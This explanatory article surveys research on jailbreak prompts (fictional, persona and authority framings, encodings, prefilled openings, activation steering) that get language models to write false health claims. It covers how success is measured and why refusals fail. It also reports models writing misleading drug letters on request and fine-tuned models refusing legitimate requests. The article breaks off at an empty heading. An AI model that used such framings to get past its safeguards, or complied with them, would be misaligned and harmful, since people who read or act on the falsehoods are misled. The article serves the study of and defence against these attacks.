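# Jailbreak prompts and false health claims from language models

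## Refusals, jailbreak prompts and how their effect is measured

A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to get past the safeguards of a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots often refuse to write false health claims when a user asks directly, so some people try to get them with jailbreak prompts. The simplest of these prompts take no technical skill. The user presents the same request as fiction, as a role for the chatbot to play, or as material from some authority.

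DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that, as of March 2026, about one-third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice. They also warn that malicious users can now produce personalised health falsehoods at negligible cost.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, including false health claims. Then developers tune it on sample instructions with good replies, and on human ratings of competing answers, until it follows most instructions and refuses some. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, an article on sycophancy in medical answers, describes this second stage as changing what the model outputs, typically without adding new knowledge. A model that refuses to write an article against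 vaccines can therefore still have the ability to write one.

Some companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's other messages, the developer who builds a product on the model, the user, and finally defaults that context alone can override. Quoted text and the results of tools such as web search have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it.

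"System instruction" usually means text that a developer uses to steer a chatbot and that users normally do not see. Prompt injection happens when a third party slips instructions into the model's input, for example on a web page that the chatbot reads. A jailbreak prompt comes from the user, who is allowed to give instructions but wants something that higher-priority rules forbid.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model or platform from producing harmful text. Refusal training is a safeguard within the model itself. A company can also add filters that screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the safeguards outside the model. A researcher who types prompts into a public website tests all of these safeguards at once and cannot tell from a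 refusal which one acted. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, runs without the developer's platform filters, so a test of it is mostly a test of its training.

### Errors, repeated falsehoods and requested ones

A false health claim is a statement about health that contradicts established medical evidence but is presented as true. Chatbots make such claims in quite different situations, which people often confuse.

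The simplest kind of false health claim is an unintended error, such as a wrong number given to someone who asks for the right dose of a medicine. DeVerna and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for fluent, confident output that is factually wrong, and OpenAI classifies wrong dosages as "execution errors".

In other cases the prompt contains the falsehood and the model repeats it, as when a doctor pastes in a discharge note with a fabricated detail and the model includes it in the summary. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites work by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts across 20 models and found that safety filters could not reliably separate true from fabricated claims written in familiar clinical language. Developers are still working out how models should handle false premises, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a clarification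 on this in August 2026.

A model may also write a falsehood because a user asked for it. OpenAI treats this under "harmful instructions", the category that includes jailbreak prompts. *Generative AI and health misinformation* makes much the same distinction, separating deliberate manipulation from unintentional errors and the passive reproduction of misleading content. More medical training should reduce errors, but by itself it does nothing to stop a model from writing false articles on request, and it may make those articles more convincing.

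Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to mislead, whereas health disinformation consists of false health claims that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, place the intent to mislead with the malicious user who exploits the platform, not with the model.

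It can be hard to decide which claims are false. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, argue that scientific uncertainty and legitimate disagreement among experts do not belong in the same category as claims that evidence has refuted. Not every test makes this distinction. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, asked models to support a set of misleading statements. Some were flatly wrong, such as the claim that smoking is good for health (it causes cancer and heart disease). The researchers described others, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, as having no clear right or wrong answer, so a model that supports the coffee statement has not clearly failed.

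### Fiction, personas and borrowed authority

A direct request asks for false content without disguise, and researchers use it as the baseline for comparing other prompts. For example, it might ask a model to write that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a harmless falsehood. A framing asks for the same claim but changes the stated reason for writing it.

Under a fictional framing, the user says the text is for fiction, such as an encyclopedia entry from an invented world. Several studies call this fictionalization. Under a persona framing, which the same studies call characterization, the user tells the model to play someone, such as a retired astronaut who is sure he saw the wall. Under an authority framing, the user presents the claim as expert, official, scientific or leaked material, for example by asking for an article based on a supposed space-agency memo. *An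 Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) found that prompts mentioning leaked documents or hidden truths were among the most effective.

The categories overlap. A doctor persona borrows a doctor's authority, and a leaked memo that nobody leaked is a small piece of fiction.

### Which replies count as failures

A model can answer a request for a false health claim with a refusal, a correction, false text with a disclaimer, or false text stated as fact. Suppose 100 requests produce 40 refusals, 20 corrections, 15 false texts with a disclaimer and 25 stated as fact. The failure rate is 60% if a researcher counts everything except refusals, 40% if they count all false text, and 25% if they count only false text stated as fact.

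That last figure is the disinformation rate, the share of requests that yield a false health claim stated as fact, without correction or disclaimer. Modi and colleagues used this rule in their 2025 audit of public chatbots. It gives a conservative count, since a disclaimer is often a single line that anyone who means to publish the text can delete. OpenAI applies a stricter rule in another field. In one of its worked examples, a user requests a terrorist recruitment pamphlet, and the sample reply condemns the group but supplies the pamphlet. OpenAI marks the reply as a violation despite the disclaimer. The more lenient rule still has some merit in health, where a clear warning does inform a reader who sees the whole reply.

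Counting every non-refusal as a success is much harder to defend. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests that were not specifically medical. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. With this method, software that looked only for stock refusal phrases scored 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) scored 4 (2.7%) as successes. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

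Phrase-matching will probably become less reliable with newer chatbots. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model may decline the harmful part of a request and offer something useful alongside the refusal. Such a reply may contain none of the stock phrases.

### When the false belief belongs to a character

Fiction is the hard case for refusals. A novelist writing about a measles outbreak may need dialogue for a grandfather who is certain that vaccines cause autism (large studies have found no link), and a chatbot that refuses to write it is a poor writing tool.

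Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, so a model that plays a role or writes a persuasive essay on request is not lying. Whether it should help depends on the likely harm. For creative work, Anthropic wants the model to weigh the value of the writing against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield". OpenAI reaches a similar result by treating truthfulness as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction, while the hard safety rules stay in place.

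So neither company's honesty rules alone forbid a false medical article that a user has openly ordered. The objection has to rest on harm, which depends on what effects the text can have outside the chat. Baydili and colleagues offer a useful principle for educational simulations, writing that material should be judged by its accuracy and honest presentation in context, and that being synthetic does not by itself make it misinformation.

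A practical test is to read the output without the prompt. If the grandfather makes his claim at the dinner table and the scene marks it as his belief, anyone who copies the page has copied part of a novel. If the output is an article with a headline and journal references, the fiction exists only in the request, which a reader who finds the article on social media will never see. The fictional framing that Yang and colleagues used was of this second kind. They told models that the text was for fictional purposes but still asked for a realistic statement with two references to peer-reviewed journals. The claim was not part of any plot, so it seems right to count that output as a failure.

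Much text falls between the two. For example, a long, eloquent speech by a fictional doctor would work as a standalone article if someone removed the quotation marks. Only a strict coder will count it as a failure. If test designers always adopt the strict coder's judgment, developers have a reason to build chatbots that refuse requests from novelists.

### The framing effect and the conversion rate

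Most jailbreak research reports an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge scores as having worked. (Where a method gets several tries at one request, studies commonly count the request once, as a success if any try works.) The number contains no baseline. Two other measures do:

*Framing effect = disinformation rate under the framing − disinformation rate for direct requests*, on the same model and topics.

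*Conversion rate = refused direct requests that succeed once reframed ÷ all refused direct requests.*

Here are three invented models, each with 100 topics and each with an attack success rate of 90%.

| Model | Direct requests that succeed | Framed requests that succeed | Framing effect | Refusals that convert | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 80 points | 80 of 90 | 89% |
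| B | 85 | 90 | 5 points | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| C | 85 | 90 | 5 points | 12 of 15 | 80% |

(For simplicity, every failed direct request in the table is a refusal.) The framing breaks Model A's safeguards. Model B has hardly any, since direct requests already produce the text 85 times out of 100, and the framing adds five. Model C has the same totals as Model B, but the framing turns 12 refusals into successes and 7 successes into failures. The conversion rate counts the 12 but not the 7, which is a good reason to report both measures.

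Real data also show that a jailbreak prompt can have similar success rates on two models but different effects. One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, DeepInception, wraps a request in layers of science fiction. On two of the models, their judge model gave it success rates of 30% (Llama 2) and 32% (Vicuna). Direct requests had succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 2 and 24% on Vicuna, so the fiction added 30 percentage points on Llama 2 and 8 on Vicuna.

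A high baseline can reflect innocuous prompts rather than weak safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Direct requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in certain categories. Many of the prompts were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The coffee question, which comes from a health test, may be innocuous too.

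### Second chances and unreliable judges

The conversion rate suits a staged experiment. Yang and colleagues began with a direct request and reframed it only if the model refused, first as fiction, then with a persona, then with the same persona in a fresh conversation. This saves work, but it also gives each refused request up to three more chances, and chatbots do not answer identically every time. If framing had no effect and a model wrote the false text on 10% of tries, three more tries would still convert 27% of refusals (1 − 0.9³).

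The proper control is to repeat the direct request unchanged, as many times as the framed version is tried. This control can be hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 prompts from a Llama 2 model at a high temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak method in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise a published comparison in which one method had 392 answers per prompt to choose from and its rival had one. They liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

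Judges bring in errors of their own. With a true positive rate *t* (the share of real successes the judge accepts) and a false positive rate *f* (the share of failures it wrongly accepts), the expected measured rate is

*measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

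Fictional framings seem especially prone to this problem. Nguyen and colleagues scored DeepInception's 150 responses in three ways. Phrase-matching counted 99 as successes, the judge model counted 56, and a classifier trained on human preferences counted none. Two of the three target models date from 2023, so these success rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, and without human labels nobody can tell which scorer was most accurate. But if a judge misreads stories more often than plain articles, the extra error becomes part of the measured framing effect, which is the success rate with the framing minus the rate without it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak method.

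## Why a new framing can defeat a refusal

If a model refuses a direct request for a false claim but writes it when told it is for a novel, something other than the claim must have changed its answer. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations but have tested them mostly on general collections of harmful requests, not on false health claims. In April 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the reasons "insufficiently understood".

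### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals are usually compatible. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that many jailbreak prompts make them conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The paper calls this failure "competing objectives".

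Researchers tried 30 kinds of prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 3% of direct requests. When the prompt also discouraged the usual wording of a refusal, it complied with 25%. When the researchers inverted those instructions, it complied with none. The two prompts had much the same form, so the difference came from what the instructions asked for. The numbers are small, though (25% is eight requests).

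If a model's objectives compete, added pressure should raise the odds of compliance by degrees. Tests of ordinary persuasion are consistent with this. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes experiments in which persuasion tactics raised compliance with requests about controlled substances from 35.3% to 51.3%.

The competing-objectives account predicts that models will be least likely to refuse a request for false health claims when complying looks most like good service, such as writing a well-organised article in a stated voice for a stated purpose. It also predicts some compliance with no framing at all, and the models in *When Helpfulness Backfires* did comply with illogical requests about drugs. But unless someone measures the strength of each objective separately, no outcome counts against the account, because compliance can always be attributed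 to helpfulness and refusal to safety. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues also described a problem they called mismatched generalization. Models learn language from a much wider range of text than the examples that teach them to refuse, so they can follow some prompts that resemble nothing they were trained to refuse.

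Disguised text is the clearest case. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests written in a standard computer encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this disguise.

Wei and colleagues put requests for text in the style of a particular website under the same heading, and these resemble an authority framing. Asked for a Wikipedia-style article, GPT-4 complied 38% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 but also failed with Claude. Claude had apparently been trained against harmful role play, but it refused a harmless request in the same prompt too, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role-play prompt whatever the request. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods still worked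 on Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for this account.

On this view, a framing's success depends on how unfamiliar it is rather than how persuasive. Developers have had years to collect role-play prompts, so a famous persona may fail on a new model while an uncommon type of document succeeds. The topic should matter too, since training examples about vaccines may do little to help a model refuse a false claim about an obscure supplement.

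### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of a model's reply. They called this shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

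To see how deep the training went, they compared each tuned model with the untuned model it came from. At every position *k* in a harmful answer they calculated

*D(k) = KL(tuned model's next-token probabilities ‖ untuned model's next-token probabilities),*

given the request and the answer so far. The KL divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions move apart. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

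Much of the effect of safety training was on how the models began their replies. When researchers started the untuned Llama model's reply with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. When they gave the tuned models the start of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write these examples seldom comply for a sentence and then refuse. Later in training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the partly harmful reply that would be penalized. This also helps explain why sampling 50 answers to each request worked so well for Chouldechova and colleagues, because a single answer that happens not to open with a refusal may be enough.

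In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a training method that suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly at tokens 20 to 100 also made models more robust when the opening words had been bypassed, as the shallow account predicts. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to models' more general tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and so predicts weaknesses later in a reply as well. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cautions that the evidence applies to selected models and settings and should not be generalized to others.

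Many newer chatbots write out reasoning before they answer, but two papers did not find this reasoning to be a dependable safeguard. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in open-weight models of moderate size, the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token already predicts whether it will refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models in which a strong refusal signal lasts through the reasoning and then collapses just before the answer. The two findings conflict on when the decision whether to refuse is made.

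Changing the genre also changes how a reply is expected to begin. A news article starts with a headline and a story with a scene, so "I cannot" doesn't fit naturally at the start of either. Once a model has begun a false health article, it should rarely correct the claims partway through. Researchers could test this by recording where corrections occur in each reply.

Still, someone using a public chatbot normally writes only the prompt. Shallow training explains why a refusal does not return after a bad start, but not why calling the text fiction prevented the refusal in the first place. *How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) applies the shallow-training explanation to disinformation. According to a reprint in Dawn, a commercial model refused to write disinformation about Australian political parties but complied when the researchers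 presented the task as a simulation. Competing objectives or mismatched generalization would explain that result equally well.

### Whether the model still registers harm

Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer revises. Researchers can turn these into a crude gauge of harm:

*harm direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.*

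The further a new prompt lies along this direction, the higher its harm reading. "The model registers harm" means only that this reading is high.

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of this method to five open-weight models and nine types of jailbreak. They concluded that jailbreak prompts activate much the same "toxic concept" as plain harmful requests, but also activate a "jailbreak concept" that makes the model more likely to comply. They also looked up the words closest to each concept. In Mistral-7B, plain harmful requests gave "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak concept gave "sure" for several methods, and "character" and "persona" for one based on role play.

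The word lists are noisy. For prompts collected from social media, the words closest to the toxic concept included "understood" and "received", which are not warnings. Intervention provides better evidence. Strengthening the toxic concept and weakening the jailbreak concept cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Language models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) shifted models' activations along the direction representing each one while the models processed harmless requests. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction led models to classify the requests as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness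 signal largely intact.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that jailbreaks differ in which of these readings they suppress. In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona framing suppressed the refusal reading but not the harm reading, automated rewording suppressed the harm reading, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations may therefore be right, with personas closer to competing objectives and disguises closer to mismatched generalization. Under the persona and the rewording, both readings rose strongly again while the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to redirect it. The rewording result conflicts with that of Zhang and colleagues, who linked the same method to "caution" and "warning". This may be because the two teams used different models and measured at different tokens.

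Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran the closest test of role play. They put harmful requests into four role-play wrappers, paired each with a harmless request of the same topic and form, and tried both on four open-weight models. Average refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. They then measured how much of the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests survived the wrapper:

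*ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,*

where *r* is the contrast for plain requests and *δ* is the contrast inside the role play. A value near 1 means full strength, and a value near 0 means that almost none is left in the original direction.

In three of the models, when role play overturned a refusal, the harm signal faded before the reply began: ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. When the refusal survived, ρ was 0.26 to 0.30 at those later tokens. Editing the activations at those tokens restored refusals, in some settings to 100%, so those activations influence whether the model refuses.

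These results call for caution for two reasons. First, in every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a short standard system instruction that the role-play versions lacked, so the role-play wrapper was not the only difference between them. Second, edits aimed at the fictional scenario made the models refuse more but not more selectively, since refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

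*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) disputes the idea that a model still recognizes a request as harmful when a new framing defeats the refusal. It reports that the harm reading was lower for requests that the model answered, and that the refusal reading tracked the harm reading. For 284 requests whose outcome changed with the wording, the refusal reading dropped by 5.0 standard deviations. If that holds for health claims, a monitor that reads activations would miss many of the requests that get past the refusal.

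### What personas may add

A chatbot's default "Assistant" is a character that training favours, and it tends to refuse harmful requests. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from three open-weight models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in their distance from the Assistant, with consultants and reviewers close to it and ghosts and bards far away. Moving a model towards or away from the Assistant changed how readily it took on other identities and how often persona jailbreaks succeeded. They conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

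The choice of persona should then matter for health claims. A sober family doctor is probably close to the Assistant persona, and a zealot is far from it. A prompt for a doctor who fervently believes in a false cure might therefore overcome more refusals than a prompt with only the job title.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a "compliant persona" signal directly to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and removing the signal brought it back to 96.8%. They infer that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. The 96.8% came from removing the signal at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, and this still restored the refusal rate to 85.9%. However, 56% of the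 steered replies were incoherent, and adding a signal to activations is not the same as describing a persona in a prompt.

Fictional framing and role play may defeat refusals in different ways. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening the refusal signal cut the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5%, but role play still succeeded 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the setup. Also suppressing the persona signal cut role play's success rate to 17.5%.

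*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers trained a classifier to separate true from false answers using the activations of Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed a role play about the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres for which there is no good medical evidence. On questions about the conversation's topic, the classifier's results flipped, so that it rated false answers as factual, while its results for basic science facts stayed roughly the same. A story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect. A long persona conversation might therefore disrupt the signal that separates true health claims from false ones much more than labelled fiction would.

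Not every persona has much effect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 demographic personas on 16 models and found that the personas had less effect on mistaken refusals as models became more capable. Demographic personas do not require a model to treat false claims as true, but the trend is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to the largest chatbots.

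### Why health falsehoods may be a special case

Instructions for a weapon look dangerous in almost any framing, but a false article about vaccines has the vocabulary, layout and tone of a true one, so a safeguard has to detect falsity as well as harm. A harm measure calibrated on requests about crime could easily miss a polite, well-referenced falsehood. Zhao and colleagues, in their online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, note that harm directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* adds that harm directions can pick up surface wording instead of meaning.

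Refusal rates suggest the same weakness. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined about 95% of requests in the violent crime category but only 47% under "Specialized Advice", which includes medical advice (GPT-4o declined 20%). This is a rough guide, because advice is not the same as disinformation. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), ten models had to write posts supporting false claims, though not specifically about health. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 and Claude Opus 5 refused 3. The other eight models refused none, so a new framing would have had few refusals to overcome.

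The harm of a health falsehood also depends on later use. A weapon recipe copied out of a novel still works. A false article does its damage when someone publishes it or acts on it, so roughly

*expected harm = probability of misuse × damage if misused.*

A genuine fictional purpose makes harm less likely, but the model cannot check whether the purpose is genuine. A model that complies may be weighing the request largely in line with Anthropic's guidance but relying on false information from the user. Researchers cannot easily distinguish this from a failed safeguard by studying activations, because the measured refusal signal would be low in both cases.

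Some claims are contested rather than plainly dangerous, like the one about coffee that Yang and colleagues used. A good chatbot should discuss these, and its training presumably rewards it for doing so. Evaluators also struggle to separate acceptable responses from unsafe ones. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, lists health misinformation among the categories with many unsafe responses, and verdicts diverged most on prompts with subtle social cues or culturally sensitive phrasing. If refusals are weak near the boundary between acceptable and unsafe, framing should matter most for claims of middling severity, because models would answer the mildest requests and refuse the worst under any framing.

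### Results that would separate the explanations

If a model refused all 100 direct requests for false health claims but complied with all 100 once they were framed as fiction, competing objectives would be a poor explanation, because conflicting pressures should make the most dangerous claims harder to obtain than the mild ones. Mismatched generalization would explain the result well if safety training did not cover the fictional framing at all.

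A filter that recognises only plain wording would also explain why a new framing can defeat a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusals are very unevenly split between the model and the filters around it. An audit of public chatbots can therefore show that a new framing works but not why, and other experiments would tell us more about the cause.

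| Explanation | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Compliance rises gradually with reasons to help and falls as claims become more dangerous | Compliance switches on all at once, however dangerous the claim |
| Mismatched generalization | Safety training on one framing leaves unfamiliar framings effective | Training on one framing protects against most others |
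| Shallow safety training | Supplying a refusal as the opening words makes a framed request fail | Models often stop and correct themselves midway through a false article |
| Persona shift | Removing the persona signal restores refusals under persona framings but not under fiction | Removing it has the same effect on both |

Most of these tests need an open-weight model and a set of false health claims graded by danger and by how settled the evidence is. Researchers would separately measure the signals for harm, falsity and refusal inside the model, first on the direct request and then on the framed one. If harm and falsity stay high while refusal drops, the model still recognizes the problem, but the framing has stopped that recognition from triggering a refusal. If the harm signal drops too, the framing has kept the model from recognizing the harm. If the harm signal was already low for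 a direct request that the model refused, the refusal probably depended on a superficial cue, such as a keyword, and almost any rewording might defeat it.

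## What models write when asked without a disguise

The explanations above all assume that a model refuses a plain request and that a framing then gets past the refusal, but models write many false health claims without refusing at all. Two studies from 2025 show how often this happened with older models. In one, researchers requested letters that contradicted basic facts about medicines, and in the other, they requested false social media posts in three tones.

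### Two names for one drug

For *When Helpfulness Backfires*, researchers asked five models to write persuasive letters warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic instead. This advice makes no sense because the two are the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, also called paracetamol.

The researchers chose 50 drugs, some common in the text that models learn from and some rare. They had found in earlier work that all five models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. A model that wrote the letter therefore had the information needed to detect what was wrong with it.

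GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21 of the 50 requests.

These numbers don't show how often models would comply with requests for more dangerous claims. A reader who followed the letter would only switch between the brand and generic versions of the same drug, and refusal training presumably concentrates on requests that could do more damage. The letter's claim could also conceivably be true. If a factory contaminates a batch, the brand can be unsafe while the generic is fine, and no model knows about a safety finding from last week. Some models may have complied because they trusted what the user told them.

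The grading is less of a worry, since a letter is easy to tell from a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply fulfilled the request and whether it explained the flaw. Human reviewers checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's replies and disagreed with the judge on one. They did not check the other models' replies this way.

### Permission to refuse

The researchers then added hints to the same requests. In one, they told the model it was allowed to refuse and encouraged it to look for a logical flaw. In another, they told it to recall how the two drug names were related before answering.

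Permission to reject requests, on its own, raised rejections from 0 to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and from 0 to 31 for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the Llama models. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama3-70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama3-8B rejected 33 requests without explaining the flaw, up from 1.

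The GPT-4 result fits the competing-objectives account well. Permission to refuse adds no medical facts, but it lets the model refuse while still following instructions. However, the same hint also suggested to the model that something might be wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of permission from the effect of suspicion. The researchers also did not report whether the hints made models reject sensible letters. They checked responses to sensible requests only in models they had retrained.

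Hints are also of limited use in practice. The researchers point out that a reminder to recall the relevant fact works only if someone knows in advance which fact is relevant. A patient who has never heard that Tylenol is acetaminophen has no reason to add such a hint, and a user who wants the false letter will leave it out. A developer could still put a general permission to refuse in the system instruction.

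### Training on 300 examples

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) removes the need for hints. The researchers took 300 good replies that GPT models had given with both hints and paired them with the original requests, without the hints. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on these pairs. The Llama training took under an hour and would cost less than $10 on rented hardware.

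To see whether the lesson carried over, they tried 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set.

| Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after | Rejected with the right reason before | Rejected with the right reason after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 5% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 0% | 70% |

The results were similar for singers, writers and places that have two names, which is impressive transfer from 300 training examples about medicines. But every test set contained the same type of error, in which the request treats two names for one thing as different things. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the training would help a model reject an article claiming that vaccines cause autism (large studies have found no link).

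The training also led the models to refuse some legitimate requests. The researchers wrote 20 requests that deserved a normal reply, including 10 based on real drug recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration, where a refusal would itself be a safety problem. The trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the trained Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers describe this as a successful balance, partly because the models always explained their refusals. That seems generous, since Llama3-8B refused 8 of the 20, and with so few requests its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

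Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed after training. Most of those benchmarks use exam-style questions, though, so they would not reveal an increase in refusals to write letters.

### Agreeing with a claim and writing one to order

The researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. It can produce false medical text without any bad intent. A patient might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, though they are the same drug, and get a fluent explanation. If the patient passes this on, it is misinformation rather than disinformation.

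Most research on medical sycophancy measures something narrower, which is whether a model endorses a false claim when someone asks a question. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials of this on five open-weight models, using 500 medical questions and one false claim for each. When the claim was in the user's first message, the models gave in 2.53% of the time. When the user instead raised it to challenge an answer that was already correct, they gave in 6.99% of the time. (An earlier study based on the same collection of questions found the opposite order.)

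Several details of the conversation mattered:

- Users who claimed to be physicians had 2.62 times the odds of success of laypeople when they challenged an answer.
- Fabricated sources raised the rate from 1.99% to as much as 3.08% in a first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to as little as 5.67% in a challenge. The models' written reasoning examined the evidence more closely in the second case.
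- Putting the verified answer in the system instruction cut the rate from 3.73% to 1.34% for first messages, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% for challenges.

The choice of question affected sycophancy more than the choice of model. In challenges, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for an especially sycophancy-prone question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average one. This is another reason not to treat a test built on drug names as a general measure of a model's resistance.

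In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, three newer commercial chatbots (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) also consistently rejected 11 vaccination myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer.

GPT-4 wrote all 50 letters partly because it is an older model. *PARROT* (2025), a test of general knowledge, found that GPT-4 followed users' false assertions 80.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 10.2%. The task probably matters too. A correction helps someone who asked a question, but it leaves someone who asked for a letter without one. A chatbot that corrects myths when answering questions may still write them up on request, so tests of its answers are poor evidence of what it will write.

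### Polite, neutral and impolite requests

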